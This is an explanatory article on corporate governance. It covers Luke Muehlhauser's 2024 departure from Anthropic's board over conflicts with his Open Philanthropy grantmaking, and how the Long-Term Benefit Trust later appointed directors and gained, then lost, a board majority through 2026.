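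One commenter under Stein-Perlman's post was about 75 percent confident that Anthropic had timed the announcement to head off bad publicity, though he guessed that Kreps's appointment had been in the works for a while. Stein-Perlman attributed the timing to coincidence or to questions from inside the company, and he believed Anthropic's statement that the arrival and the departure were unrelated. A company can't find and appoint a director in a few days, so the post may have hurried the press release but is very unlikely to have caused the appointment. It is even less likely to have caused Muehlhauser's departure, since his seat was due to pass to the Trust in July anyway.

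### Two explanations

Zvi Mowshowitz reported Muehlhauser's own explanation in *AI #69* (June 2024), an issue of his weekly newsletter on AI. According to Mowshowitz, Muehlhauser resigned because the seat conflicted with his work at Open Philanthropy and its policy advocacy. Mowshowitz gave this a single sentence, so it is unclear from his account who first saw a problem or whether a particular grant or board decision caused it.

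This is compatible with Anthropic's announcement, because if the seat was getting in the way of his grantmaking, giving it up let him focus on that work. Lack of time was probably not the main reason he left, since outside directors usually work very part-time, though most people reading the announcement would have assumed it was. Companies seldom mention a conflict of interest when they thank a departing director, least of all in an announcement about a new director. The account Mowshowitz reported is more specific and less convenient for both organisations, which is some reason to give it more weight.

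The "policy advocacy" was probably advocacy that Open Philanthropy paid for, since its AI teams did very little themselves. In the post defending his grantmaking around the end of 2024, Muehlhauser, who uses the name lukeprog on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that organisations his team had directed money to regularly pushed for policies that nearly all the frontier companies seemed to oppose, as well as some they supported. He also wrote that he thought those companies needed "substantial regulatory guardrails". The post doesn't prove what his grantees were doing in May 2024, but he had already proposed licensing in 2023, and a director of Anthropic could understandably find this part of his day job awkward.

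### Whether he needed to leave

Mowshowitz saw no conflict. He thought something might be very wrong at Anthropic if the company believed that a director shouldn't advocate for strong regulation, or that doing so looked bad. He acknowledged that there was a "behind the scenes" story but thought outsiders had to be sceptical of it. He also suspected that Muehlhauser had given up the wrong job, because the board seat was the more important one.

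His first point has some force for a company whose charter commits it to developing AI responsibly. A director could in good conscience tell such a board that it should welcome strict rules. But companies and campaigners often agree that there should be a law and disagree about what it should say. That June, for example, California legislators were still amending SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Anthropic had an interest in the wording, and so did many of the groups that might ask Open Philanthropy for money. A director who heard which clauses the company wanted to remove could not properly advise a group that was trying to keep them. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of lobbying "to kill and water down regulation". If that is even partly right, the conflict of interest was real, though it would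 also support Mowshowitz's suspicion that something was wrong at the company.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post wondered why Muehlhauser and Open Philanthropy could not have managed the conflict. The commenter's impression was that Open Philanthropy funded very little applied policy work, and that most of it was on things Anthropic supported, such as the science of testing AI models and a bigger budget for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency. The commenter noticed no change in Open Philanthropy's approach to policy after Muehlhauser left the board, and thought Open Philanthropy could easily have found somebody with similar beliefs to take the seat. The commenter admitted being unimpressed by the output of Muehlhauser's team, which made it easier to conclude that the board was the better use of his time.

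The claim about the grants is hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's later statement that his grantees regularly pushed for policies the companies opposed. He knew the grants much better than an outside commenter, although he was also defending his own team. Both accounts could be roughly right if such grantees were few in 2024 and later became more numerous or outspoken. In that case, the conflict would have been mild when he resigned and worsened if he had stayed.

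Recusing himself would have meant handing many proposals to colleagues, and Muehlhauser may not have had enough of them. In an undated forum comment, lukeprog said that Open Philanthropy was not spending more on AI safety mainly because it lacked staff, and that it was struggling to find qualified people. Recusal also would not have reassured applicants who were uneasy about the funder as a whole, because his board seat would have put them off even if he never saw their proposals. He acknowledged in his later post that some organisations may prefer money from funders with no past or present connections to AI companies.

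### Two similar decisions

In December 2023, Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, resigned from the Trust. Anthropic later said he did so to preempt "any potential conflicts of interest" that might arise with RAND's policy work. Two months before he resigned, RAND's spokesperson had told Politico that Matheny's role on the Trust had been reviewed for such conflicts. Like Muehlhauser, Matheny kept his policy job and gave up his role at Anthropic.

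Matheny's position was easier than Muehlhauser's in one respect, because a trustee does not vote on the company's affairs as a director does. If Matheny thought even a potential conflict was reason enough to leave, it is not surprising that Muehlhauser came to the same view five months later. Mowshowitz could still reply that both men were too cautious and that Anthropic lost two people who took the dangers of AI seriously.

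Holden Karnofsky went the opposite way. His tie to Anthropic was his marriage, so he left the funder's staff, although by then he no longer did much grantmaking. He wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) that he would stay on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for the time being. Stein-Perlman guessed at the time that Open Philanthropy wanted to distance itself from Anthropic. Two departures in one year are consistent with that guess, but Muehlhauser and Karnofsky may also have decided independently that they each had one role too many.

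### Why Kreps was not his replacement

Kreps filled the board's fifth seat, which had been empty until then, and Muehlhauser's seat then became the vacant one. Many people believed that Kreps had taken Muehlhauser's seat, an easy mistake because Anthropic announced both changes together and the board had four members before and after. The commenter who questioned the resignation also made this mistake and removed the claim after Stein-Perlman corrected it.

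Nobody seems to have tried to fill the seat before the Trust gained control of it in July. Stein-Perlman came to think this was because of the approaching handover. A successor would have served for about two months before the trustees could replace them, and few people would join a board for that. His "weak impression" that Open Philanthropy had the right to name the successor is unconfirmed. If he was right, Open Philanthropy gave up two months of influence, which he still considered a bad decision.

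The same schedule weakens the case that Muehlhauser had to leave in May. He could have stayed until July and left the decision to the trustees, who might well have kept him. The handover also explains only the first two months of the vacancy. The trustees did not add their second director, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, until May 2025, so the seat was empty for a year, and for about ten months of that time the Trust could have filled it. There can be innocent reasons for such a delay, such as a good candidate who first has to sell shares in a competitor, but Anthropic has not given one.

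Stein-Perlman had predicted that the Trust's next appointment would fill Muehlhauser's old seat. The Trust next appointed Hastings, so he is the closest Muehlhauser has to a successor.

### How the Trust got its majority

Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven seats, and two more directors joined in early 2026.

| Director | Joined | Chosen by | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | May 2024 (left May 2026) | The Trust | Chief executive of Confluent |
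| Reed Hastings | May 2025 | The Trust | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | February 2026 | Probably the Trust | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors |
| Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | The Trust | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis |

It is unclear whether the Trust appointed Liddell. Anthropic described his career, including his time as a deputy chief of staff in the first Trump White House, but did not say who had appointed him. Reasoning that stockholders elect only the Amodeis and Razavi, loops inferred that the Trust had. That inference holds only if Daniela Amodei has a stockholders' seat, but Stein-Perlman has guessed that Anthropic counts her as one of the Trust's directors.

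When Narasimhan joined on April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. Under both theories, the Trust had four of the seven directors that day, but the earlier counts differ. If Daniela Amodei counted as a Trust appointee, the Trust would already have had three of five directors when Hastings joined in 2025, and the announcement would have come almost a year late. By loops's count, the Trust had two of five after Hastings joined, three of six after Liddell and four of seven after Narasimhan, which fits the announcement better.

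If loops is right, the trustees took about 17 months to use a power they had held since November 2024. Their majority lasted 38 days. Kreps stepped down on May 22, presumably because of a conflict of interest of his own, according to loops. That left three directors from the Trust and three from the stockholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie on any matter in which he had no conflict. The trustees had not replaced Kreps by October 7, six weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic said that the Trust's directors will make up a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. That number includes empty seats, so the statement can be true even if the Trust's directors are not a majority of the sitting directors.

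### Do the new directors know enough about AI safety?

Stein-Perlman mainly regretted that no safety-focused director replaced Muehlhauser. Before becoming a grantmaker, Muehlhauser had run a research institute focused on the dangers of superhuman AI. Writing as lukeprog, he said his own view since 2010 had been that if anyone built superintelligence under roughly current conditions, everyone would probably die or lose nearly all their power, though he was more agnostic once he took other people's opinions into account. None of the four later directors came to the board from similar work. Dario Amodei knows a great deal about AI and its risks, but he runs the company that the outside directors are supposed to oversee.

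The Trust has changed in a similar way. Stein-Perlman regarded Matheny and Paul Christiano, who left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, as its two experts on AI safety, and neither is there now. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the four trustees as of October: Stubbs; Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. A fifth trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to become an Anthropic executive, an uncomfortable precedent because trustees are meant to be independent of management.

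When the Trust appointed Bernanke, Anthropic (2026) said that it picks trustees for expertise across many areas. Daniela Amodei pointed to his experience of how economies cope with sudden change, which is relevant to a technology that may put many people out of work. He had also endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, which suggests that he takes the more extreme risks seriously. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the company's filing that October and concluded that the Trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

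The case for directors of this sort is reasonable. Outside directors don't test models themselves. The trustees receive reports on a new model's abilities and safeguards before its release, and people who have run large organisations are used to noticing when a manager's report leaves something out. Narasimhan comes from an industry that has to prove its products safe before it can sell them. An experienced outsider can catch a company breaking its own safety rules, but would find it much harder to notice that the rules are too weak, because that takes an independent opinion about what the models might do. One specialist among the seven would help a good deal with this, and the trustees could have appointed one in October without removing anybody, because a seat was empty.

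Better directors would not settle who has final authority, however. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who at the company "actually gets to say no" when safety and commerce conflict. Under the structure Anthropic set out for its listing, the seven co-founders together hold 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote, enough to elect every director the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them.
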